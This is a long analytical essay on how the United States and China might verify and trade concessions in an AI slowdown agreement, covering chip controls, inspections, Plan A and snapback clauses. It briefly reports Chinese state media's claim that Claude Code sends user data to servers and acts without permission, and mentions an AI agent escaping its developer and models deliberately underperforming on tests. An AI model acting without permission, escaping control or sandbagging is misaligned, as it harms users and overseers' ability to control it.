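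Beijing sometimes changes what companies do without issuing a formal order. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, a report by China's national vulnerability database of what it called a backdoor in Claude prompted Alibaba to ban the model internally. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, so Alibaba may have had other reasons for the ban. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

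Ordering companies to remove a chatbot feature is much easier than ordering them to slow their research. Anyone can open Doubao and see whether the custom agents are gone. Chinese officials, much like foreign ones, would need inspectors and chip records to find out whether a developer had started a forbidden training run.

Chinese developers also have reasons to evade such an order. In September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his blog that AI would probably match his specialised programming within six months to a year. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he kept working on AI because "other companies' models would develop all the same" if he delayed training. One engineer's blog is weak evidence about a whole industry, but American executives give the same reason for not stopping.

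China's government and its AI companies may have different goals. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, talk about reaching AGI. If Chan is right, Beijing could promise not to build AGI without changing its own plans much, but it would then have to police its most ambitious developers.

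Whether Beijing would do so is harder to judge. A China-US Focus article claims that China has the "institutional strength" to develop and regulate AI at the same time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements, including one that mankind should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These statements show that Chinese leaders take the idea seriously but do not commit China to stopping at any particular point.

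### The conditions of 30 August

Before the September talks, Beijing asked Washington to prove that it could control its companies. The request appeared in *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", 2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV. Chinese officials often use the account to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Much of the post attacks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for sending data about users to remote servers and acting without their permission.

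The post's first condition is that the two countries separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also says, in Bloomberg's translation, that "this line must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", so Beijing would not accept a list of threats written in Washington. The Center for American Progress agrees that this distinction is the right place to start and suggests a narrow definition that the two governments could widen later.

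Even a narrow definition would be difficult, because both governments treat competition as a security matter. In his September essay, summarised by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI. The first was that hostile forces would use it to influence Chinese opinion. The fourth was that certain countries would hold others back with export blacklists, technology controls and closed models. On this view, the chip controls that Washington defends as a security measure are a security threat.

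The two lists overlap. Chen included attacks on critical infrastructure, and Bessent has spoken of keeping cyber capabilities away from non-state groups. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, wrote that the countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". This is a useful test, because it would cover an AI agent that escapes its developer but not a popular Chinese chatbot. However, Werbach warns that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give up its own. Accidents and attacks by third parties are therefore the most promising candidates for a joint list.

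The second condition is that American rules bind American companies first. In the translation that the Center for American Progress quotes, the post raises the question of whether Washington should start by investigating its own companies. It also calls for those companies to disclose the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms" and to let in outside auditors.

The center replies that the United States has mostly done this already. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and some members of Congress want hearings. Illinois will require audits. The center also counts the restrictions on American releases as part of what the United States has done.

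The investigations are a reasonable response to the first request. The audits are only promised so far, since they begin sixteen months after the post appeared and depend on one state's law.

The center's case is weakest on publication. The administration has not published its testing framework, although the center itself has demanded that it do so and others have sued to force its release. The center thinks the secrecy is "likely unsustainable". Even if the framework were published, that might not satisfy the request. The post complains that Claude Code collects data on users' location and identity, so "identification mechanisms" probably means the methods Anthropic uses to identify its users.

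The center sees the order of 2 June as a sign that Washington is now willing to act, but Yuyuan Tantian sees it as a retreat from an earlier version. That version would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final one allows 30 and makes participation voluntary.

The suspension of foreign access in June is just as ambiguous. It restricted an American company, but Beijing could also see it as another way to keep American technology from foreigners. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials already question why Anthropic denies China access to Mythos for normal purposes. An order that also limited what Anthropic's own researchers could do with the model would have been more convincing evidence of restraint.

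The center is right that American companies face real restrictions, but "mostly already achieved" is an overstatement. Washington would also be entitled to ask for the same in return, and Beijing would then have to let outsiders audit DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### What each side can see

Chinese observers can learn a great deal about American companies from public documents, without spying. Yuyuan Tantian, which read these documents with hostility, based much of its August post on Anthropic's documentation and on complaints that programmers had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 19 September it reported that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy thirteen times since 2023, and it examined the company's advertisements for three intelligence jobs, according to Bloomberg's *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks*.

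American employees also speak up. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. Signing a letter is much safer than revealing a secret project, but the letter suggests that many employees would object to such a project.

Chinese developers reveal more about their finished models than American developers do, because they publish so many of the weights. Published weights do not show what a developer is training now, however. Chinese testers have less access to American models, and Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025.

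Chinese employees also speak publicly, within limits. Liu wrote frankly in a blog post about competition between companies but cut short a passage about communism because he worried it would not get past the censors. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a far greater risk.

Companies that run their own models can learn more about who uses them. Anthropic says it can trace some queries to individual researchers at Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese company can collect similar records on people who use its website, but it learns nothing about those who download its weights and run them elsewhere.

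| Evidence | What China can learn about American developers | What the United States can learn about Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | What users can find through paid access, where companies allow it | What anyone can find by running and altering the weights |
| Employees | Open letters, blogs and leaks to the press | Some blogs, within the limits of censorship |
| Courts and regulators | Lawsuits, state investigations and, from 2028, signs of whether Illinois enforces its audits | Registration lists, but not full security assessments |
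| Customer records | Queries to Chinese servers, but none from downloaded models | Queries that Chinese developers send to American models |
| Unreleased models | What companies disclose or employees leak | Very little |

Inspectors could fill some of these gaps, but both countries have reasons to keep them out. A Chinese scholar quoted in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* says commercial confidentiality and national security secrecy hinder outside checks on military AI. The same obstacles would apply to a company's most advanced civilian models.

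China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty and accepting their legal jurisdiction, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that follows China. So Beijing would probably want any foreign inspectors to work under Chinese law, with Chinese officials deciding what they could see.

### Whether control makes a promise worth more

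A Chinese promise may seem worth more than an American one, because Beijing can make its companies obey. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably believes its own developers are under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

A government's control over its developers helps it keep its word if it means to, but also helps it hide cheating if it doesn't. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The US government can classify projects too, so the difference is one of degree, but American employees can turn to a freer press and more independent courts.

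A small difference in each person's chance of leaking a secret can make a large difference to the chance of a leak from a big project. Suppose 1,000 people in each country know about a secret training programme. If each American has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the individual chance in China is a tenth of that, the chance of a leak there is 10 percent.

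Suppose that each government has an 80 percent chance of sincerely trying to keep its promise. If it tries, the chance that all its developers obey is 80 percent in the United States and 95 percent in China. These rates are invented to illustrate how obedience and secrecy work against each other.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The government is sincere and every developer obeys | 64% | 76% |
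| A developer breaks the promise against the government's wishes | 16% | 4% |
| The government itself decides to break it | 20% | 20% |
| Someone breaks it and no leak follows within a year | 13% | 22% |

In this example, China keeps its promise more often than the United States does, yet an undetected Chinese breach is more likely than an undetected American one. Outsiders would have to discover about 45 percent of Chinese breaches, instead of 10 percent, to make the two risks equal. The risks would also be about equal, without any extra inspections, if Beijing had a 90 percent chance of being sincere. A dispute over whose promise is worth more is therefore partly a dispute over motives, which studying Chinese company law cannot settle.

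In the example, nearly half of the likely American breaches come from companies that defy or deceive their own government, so stronger federal law would help. Most of the likely Chinese breaches come from the government itself, and giving Beijing even more power over its developers would not prevent those. A government can save the agreement by punishing one disobedient company, but a state that decides to cheat can involve several companies at once.

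Beijing's control over its developers helps the United States in one way. If inspectors catch a Chinese developer cheating, Beijing will find it hard to claim that it was powerless, whereas Washington can more easily blame a private company. But foreign governments may overestimate Beijing's control. If they assume every Chinese developer acts on orders, they could mistake one company's cheating for a state decision and abandon the agreement too soon.

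### Identical duties and identical results

Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese developers "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies in both countries would have the same duty, but American companies would mostly decide for themselves what to share, while Chinese officials could influence what Chinese companies shared. Audits raise a similar problem. Illinois requires independent auditors, whereas a state regulator supervises China's security assessments. Both governments could truthfully report that someone had checked their developers' models, though the checks would not be equally independent.

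Equal inspections would not give both sides the same chance of catching a breach either. Suppose inspectors in each country have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret training project. With the leak rates used above, the total monthly chance of discovery is about 17 percent in the United States and 11 percent in China. An American project would stay hidden for an average of about six months, and a Chinese one for about nine. In the worked case, a follower that trained secretly at its normal speed while the leader stopped would catch up in six months, on average before anyone found out.

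To make the average detection times equal, inspectors in China would need about a 16 or 17 percent chance of detecting a violation each month, which they could get by making more visits or seeing more at each site. Beijing could fairly call this a heavier duty. It could also ask for something comparable on closed American models, which it can examine less fully. To match what American testers already get from published Chinese weights, American companies would have to give Chinese testers much deeper access than they sell to customers.

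The United States would have more legal work to do. If both governments promised that their developers would report serious incidents within three days, China could probably issue the requirement through its existing regulators. The United States has mostly used voluntary programmes, so it might need Congress to pass a law before it could confidently make the same promise.

Requiring identical results, meaning the same chance of exposing a hidden project in either country, would be fairer but harder to write into an agreement, because officials can count inspections, laws and reports but can only estimate that chance. To test it, each government could run a harmless secret project and see whether the other's inspectors found it. But a government that wanted fewer inspections would have a reason to hide its test project badly, to make detection look easier than it is.

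## Exchanging unlike steps: packages, order and revision

Two governments can also match each other by promising different things. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for limits on new bases in the Pacific, and neither navy had to say how many battleships a base was worth. The United States and China could make the same kind of trade over AI. For example, the United States could pause training if China delayed publishing weights.

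Such a package can work only if each government prefers it to no agreement, can see whether the other is doing its part, and would not gain by stopping first.

### The price of one step in terms of another

Suppose the leader rates its loss from a month without training stronger models at 5, in whatever unit it likes, and its benefit from a month in which the follower withholds its weights at 7. The follower rates its loss from withholding weights for a month at 4, and its benefit from a month's pause by the leader at 8. The leader would then pause for up to 1.4 months (7/5) for each month of withholding, and the follower would ask for a pause of at least half a month (4/8). Any rate between those two leaves both better off. At one month for one month, the leader gains 2 and the follower 4.

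If the leader valued the withheld weights at only 2, it would offer no more than 0.4 months, and no exchange rate would suit both sides. Better inspections would not help, because the obstacle would be the exchange rate rather than the risk of cheating.

The equal cost rule requires the two governments to agree on what each side loses. In an exchange, each government only has to judge its own position. Either can still exaggerate to get a better rate, but if it asks for too much, it loses a deal it wanted.

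### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States makes wise choices and other countries react as they plausibly would. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement with China delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes an agreement in which the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Each government would send inspectors to the other's factories. They would find most existing chips by looking for very large data centres, and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips would then move to licensed sites that the other side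 could audit, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, but under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

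The plan predicts that China would agree because it shares the United States' fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. The plan does not rely on goodwill to make the tie last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years, and gives this as a reason to keep raising the ceiling while the AI agreement holds.

If the agreement failed, both countries could have far more chips than when it began. Plan A would therefore put new data centres where the rival could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement would risk losing the computing power it hoped to use.

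The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A would fail before these questions arose. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which he considers the concessions Washington is least likely to make. He thinks Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the terms of the example above, he doubts that any exchange rate would suit both countries. He also thinks the plan depends on each country having the other's strengths, with Washington directing industry as Beijing does and Beijing opening its records as an American company might.

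Friedman is just as doubtful about the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. Nuclear powers can hide missiles and use them to strike back after an attack, but they could not hide a data centre. In a crisis each government might attack first for fear of losing its chance, or destroy billions of dollars of chips over a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to host them.

According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually put the probability of something like it happening at between 3 and 15 percent. They think there is a 48 percent chance that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade, or about 6 percent a year if the risk were constant.

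A similar critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A describes how each side could ruin the other but not how they would settle a disagreement before it escalated that far. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese method that lets models learn on the job, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban covering both countries.

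One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even this one "a significant improvement over the status quo". The critic still objected that, while radar can show that a missile is in the air, experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, so a government could not be sure when its rival would pull the lever. China might also pull it for other reasons, if it judged that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

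The worked case gives some support to that last worry. If both sides' stocks quadrupled under the agreement and each then destroyed the other's new chips, the leader would lose 300 units and the follower 45. The ratio would be the same as before, but a country that had built its economy on 400 units would lose much more.

The threat may matter less if secret projects are not worth attempting. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding under Plan A. A reader of its blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. But China would also get that slowdown by signing and complying, so the objection gives good reason to think it might sign but little reason to think it would cheat.

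### Supervised access and a joint laboratory

Smaller exchanges avoid some of these problems. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written ahead of the May 2026 summit, proposes that the United States offer certain important Chinese companies limited use of Anthropic's Mythos to search their own software for weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a token cap would limit how much the companies could ask. In return, China would show restraint.

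The essay does not define that restraint. It makes the offer just after predicting that Washington will tighten chip controls, so restraint may mean not retaliating. Elsewhere it ties deeper cooperation to measurable changes in how China uses cyber weapons, which would be more valuable but much harder to measure. A package needs a more definite commitment in return, such as a 90-day delay before Chinese developers publish new weights.

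With that addition, the exchange would work fairly well. Both sides could count the tokens and see the publication dates, and either could stop the next day. The Chinese companies would keep the repairs they had already made, so the offer would suit several rounds of testing better than one. The cap would also leave little to distil. The main difficulty is that the Chinese companies would have to show their code to engineers from an American company that Chinese state media accuse of spying on its users.

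The essay also proposes a rule for sudden advances. If a new model exceeds the current best by an agreed margin, the developer's country, whether the United States or China, would allow the other a "defensive catch-up period". Because the duty falls on whichever country is ahead, neither has to accept a permanent place in the ranking.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose removing the ranking altogether by merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged lab would get enough public money to own the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the compute for running them roughly equally. They think ordinary disarmament does not suit AI, because a country that gives up missiles can spend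 the money on schools, whereas one that gives up AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. A model costs almost nothing to copy, however, so the leader can share it and still have it.

Chips cannot be copied, so the leader would have to give some up for both sides to have equal shares. If the two sides in the worked case pooled all 115 units to run the joint model and split them equally, each would get 57.5. The leader would hand over 42.5 units, almost three times what the follower owns. Washington could make this large transfer more gradual by giving the follower a larger share of new chips.

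The joint laboratory is meant to stop either country from sharing an inferior model while keeping a better one for itself. This works only while the laboratory remains the best in the world. If an American company or a secret Chinese project overtook it, the other country would be behind again and might not know. The two governments would still need to limit and inspect every other large developer, so they would also need a compute agreement.

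### Chips as a bargaining counter

Washington could instead offer China more computing power in return for restraint. The offer has lost some of its appeal if Bessent is right that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Rented compute may be worth more to them. It is also easier to take back than chips already shipped to Shanghai, because a data centre in Malaysia can end a contract at once.

The United States has made such rentals harder. On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires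 licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures agree if the more advanced chip scores a little over twice as high as the H100. A Chinese developer with sole use of 750 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but would need two years for the largest known Chinese training run.

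Beijing protested at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the rule. The commerce ministry asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later, the commerce ministry extended a pause on its ban on mineral exports to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

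Nobody seems to have designed the rule to obtain Chinese restraint. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and notes that Trump often takes such action before meeting Xi. But Washington can grant or refuse licences, so it could still use the rule to bargain. For example, it could approve a certain amount of rented compute each quarter for Chinese developers that delayed publishing their weights or let in auditors.

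Both governments have several chances to exchange concessions, starting with the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff truce and China's pause on further rare-earth controls then run out on 10 January 2027. Companies can comment on the chip rule until 19 January, the minerals pause ends on 27 January, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

The larger dispute is whether the controls make an agreement more likely. Their defenders say that China will sign only if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. On this view, the United States should lift the controls as part of a deal, because lifting them earlier would remove China's main reason to negotiate. Critics reply that an agreement also needs trust, which the controls keep damaging, and that China will accept nothing less than an equal ceiling. *Before parity* supports the critics on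 one point, arguing that the two countries cannot have a credible conversation about governance until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union did in nuclear talks.

The worked case suggests why the argument is so hard to settle. Suppose each government values the extra safety from a deal as much as eight months of lead. The leader then gains the equivalent of eight months minus any lead it gives up, and the follower gains eight months plus that same amount.

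| Lead expected without a deal | Deal | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Freeze, lead stays at 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 months | Common ceiling, the two end level | 2 | 14 |
| 12 months | Freeze, lead stays at 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 months | Common ceiling, the two end level | −4 | 20 |

If chip controls raise the expected lead from six months to twelve, China has more reason to sign either deal, as the defenders say. But the United States has less reason to sign, and no longer wants the common ceiling at all. The Plan A author who answered the critique above made the general point that the side falling behind wants a deal more than the side in front. Controls therefore give Washington useful leverage only if it is prepared to give up some of the lead they produce.

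The critics' claim that China would accept only an equal ceiling does not follow from these numbers, since even the freeze leaves China better off than no deal. Whether the claim holds depends on how much Beijing dislikes signing a document that ranks it second. Japan accepted a lower ceiling in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal twelve years later, which suggests such a deal is possible but may not last.

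Washington could keep the controls and still answer part of the criticism by saying now which ones it would relax, and in exchange for what. But it might not be able to keep that promise. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and Democrats are signalling that they will press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

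### Two packages compared

In package (a), both sides limit work on more capable models to 5 percent of their compute, as in the allocation rule, which again cuts the leader's work from 50 units to 5 and the follower's from 12 to 0.75. Assuming again that capability follows the logarithm of compute, the leader loses the equivalent of 19 months' growth in frontier training runs, and the follower loses 23. If both publish their safety research and can use all of it, the leader's loss falls to about 13 months and the follower's to about 5. Whether the follower loses more than the leader, or less than half as much, therefore depends on how useful that research turns out to be.

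The follower's 0.75 units is 750 chips, about as many as one overseas data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the new rule without the exporter needing a licence. A follower that secretly rented that many would double its work on stronger models, so the package would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones. Rodriguez and Cox mention a milder limit in their summary of an interview about Plan A, which reserves 80 percent of compute for customers and leaves 20 percent for research and development. Under that limit, the leader would have 20 units for research and development and the follower 3, so 750 secretly rented chips would add only a quarter to the follower's research and development compute.

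In package (b), the leader stops training stronger models for six months while the follower withholds the weights of any model above a threshold. The leader stays at 6 points. The follower catches up by climbing from 0 to 6, or reaches 3 if having less to copy halves its speed.

The threshold determines whether the follower gives up anything. If it is 3 points, a follower at full speed withholds its models for the last three months, but one at half speed withholds nothing because it reaches 3 only as the package ends. The threshold would have to be set at the follower's present level, 0, to affect every new model from the start.

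| Rule | (a) Both limit capability work to 5 percent | (b) Training pause for withheld weights |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | No, 5 units against 0.75 | In effect yes for training, since the follower cannot pass 6 points in time, but not for weights |
| Equal amount cut | No, 45 units against 11.25 | No common unit to compare |
| Proportional cut | Nearly, 90 percent against 94 | Only in form, as each gives up all of one activity |
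| Equal cost | Depends on published research | Only if six months of publishing is worth as much to one side as six months of progress is to the other |
| Equal security | No, the leader can switch 95 units back to capability work and the follower 14.25 | No, the leader can train in secret, while the follower can do permanent damage by publishing |

Package (a) fits the proportional rule more closely than package (b) fits any rule about quantities. But package (b) may be easier to sign, because it doesn't require an audit of how every chip in either country is used. With the values in the earlier example, exchanging six months for six months gives the leader a gain of 12 and the follower a gain of 24.

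Under those values, the leader loses the same amount from each month of the pause. But the sixth month probably hurts it more than the first, because it removes the last of its lead. If the leader paused for only four months in exchange for six months of withheld weights, it would stay two months ahead. Under the same values, the leader would gain 22 and the follower 8, so both would still prefer this deal to none.

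Package (b) has a weak point, because only half of it is visible. China would have to rely on inspectors to know that American companies had stopped. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each month of finding a secret training run, the United States would have about a one in four chance of hiding one for the whole six months. China might therefore ask for more inspections in return for its silence, or for a longer pause to make up for the risk.

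### Small steps or one bargain

A government that signs a package may still be tempted to leave it early. Suppose that keeping a package is worth 1 a month to each side, compared with no deal. A side that cheats gets 3 a month until the other notices, which takes two months, and nothing after that. With twelve months left, a side gets 12 by keeping the package and 6 by cheating, but with five months left it gets only 5 by keeping the package and still gets 6 by cheating.

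Each side knows that the other will be tempted to cheat near the end of the package. If both expect this, the package effectively ends sooner, and the temptation starts earlier too. The parties could reduce the problem by detecting breaches faster. If discovery took one month, cheating would benefit a party only in the last two months. They could also renew the package while it still had more than six months to run, so that neither ever reached the period when cheating is tempting.

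Dividing a package into small steps limits how much the honest side can lose. In package (b), the leader could pause for one month while the follower withheld its weights, and both could then decide whether to continue. The leader would lose at most two months of progress if it found the follower publishing in the second month. If the follower discovered that the leader had never paused, it could publish the weights it had withheld.

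Friedman prefers this approach to Plan A. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and add a notice period before withdrawal and laws that survive a change of president. The first measures he considers worthwhile include notifications, crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, and conditional relief from export controls. Most could begin without the monitoring equipment that Plan A needs, much of which does not exist yet.

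But small steps can be too slow. If each round takes three months to negotiate, the two governments complete four in a year, while frontier training runs grow by a factor of 4.2. They might spend that year limiting models that no longer matter. One large bargain also lets a government accept a bad term on chips in return for a good one on weights, whereas separate rounds require every exchange to be worth signing by itself. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be divided into smaller ones.

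The exchange should probably begin with visible, reversible steps. For three months, Washington could license a fixed amount of rented compute while Chinese developers delayed releasing their model weights. Neither side would lose much if the other stopped, and each would learn whether the other kept its word before they tried package (b). The harder promises about training could follow as inspectors gained experience.

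### Snapback and review

A snapback clause frees one side from its limits if the other breaks its own. China's pause on its minerals ban works similarly. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to American chip controls, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. The latest extension lasts two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Unless Beijing acts by 27 January, the ban returns automatically. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout.

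Short renewal periods give the other side a regular reason to comply, but they also make companies reluctant to invest, because a two-month commitment is too short to justify building a factory. An AI agreement would face the same tradeoff, and a term of six months to a year would fit the pace at which models change.

The same snapback clause would give the two sides unequal power. Under package (a), it would free far more compute for the leader than for the follower. Under package (b), the leader could resume training but could not recover the months it had lost or recall weights the follower had published. The two sides might therefore agree on different responses to each other's violations. If the follower released weights some months early, the leader could be allowed to train for that many months. If the leader secretly trained a model, the follower could be allowed to rent extra compute,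 which would hurt Washington without making a dangerous model public.

If both governments must agree that a breach has happened, the accused can block the finding, and if each decides alone, either can invent a breach when it wants to leave. The critique of Plan A mentions the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to produce different results from those the stronger country could force on the weaker. It also expresses doubt that Washington and Beijing would both trust any tiebreaker. A compromise would let the injured side immediately suspend a matching step for thirty days, and extend the suspension only if a panel that includes members from third countries found a breach. Scher and colleagues use a similar thirty-day limit for emergency changes to their training cap.

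The response to a breach by one company should also be smaller than the response to a breach by a government. If Moonshot published a model early and Beijing punished the company, Washington would lose more by abandoning the agreement than by asking for compensation.

The bargain may stop suiting the two sides even if both keep every promise, because the quantities it was based on can change. Under package (a), large chip sales could raise the follower from 15 units to 50. Its 5 percent would then grow from 0.75 units to 2.5, and the leader's advantage would fall from 6.7 times to 2 times. The parties could agree in advance on a range for this ratio, say from 5 to 9, and reopen the terms whenever the ratio left it. Chips promised in return for restraint should also arrive in instalments, since they will be worth less to China once Huawei's chips improve.

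A change in the lead would disrupt package (b) more than package (a). If the text requires the United States to pause, it makes no sense once a Chinese model is ahead. If it requires whichever side is ahead to pause, the duty passes automatically to the new leader, but each country then has a reason to look like the follower and might make its models underperform on the deciding test. A narrow lead would also be hard to confirm, because each side's date for reaching a given level could be wrong by two months, so a measured lead of less than four months might not exist. When the measured lead is that small, the two sides could drop the exchange and take on the same duty.

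### Breakout from stored compute

If both sides keep buying chips during a slowdown, they can end up able to move faster than before it. Suppose both stocks double every year under package (a). After two years the leader has 400 units and the follower 60, but they may use only 20 and 3 for stronger models. If the agreement then collapses and both stop serving customers, the leader can put all 400 units into training at once. Without the agreement, it would have been using about 200 for training.

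After two years of growth, the leader could use all its chips to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 7 days, down from 29, and the follower could do the same in 48 days, down from 193. Either side could train a model well beyond the old limit before diplomats had arranged a meeting, and the leader could do it six weeks sooner. Breakout is therefore mainly a worry for the follower, although the leader would also have to fear a follower that prepared in secret and moved first.

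*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, still defends letting compute grow, provided that the parties prepare in advance for the agreement to fail. The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to provide that preparation. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader suggested instead that the two countries and their allies destroy many of their chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories, so that a return to the race would take 10 to 20 years.

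The author answered that secret projects would then matter more. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when compute is abundant, but it might matter after countries have given up most of their compute. In the worked case, if both sides destroyed 90 percent of their chips, the leader would have 10 units and the follower 1.5. A follower that had hidden 1.7 units, 1.5 percent of the original total, would have more than doubled its stock.

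Letting each side replace worn-out chips but add no others would avoid both extremes. The stocks would stay at 100 and 15, so neither side could attempt a larger breakout than it could have on the day it signed, and 1.7 hidden units would remain a small addition. The follower would have to accept the present ratio for as long as the limit lasted, and might ask for something in return, such as the right to replace its old chips with better ones.
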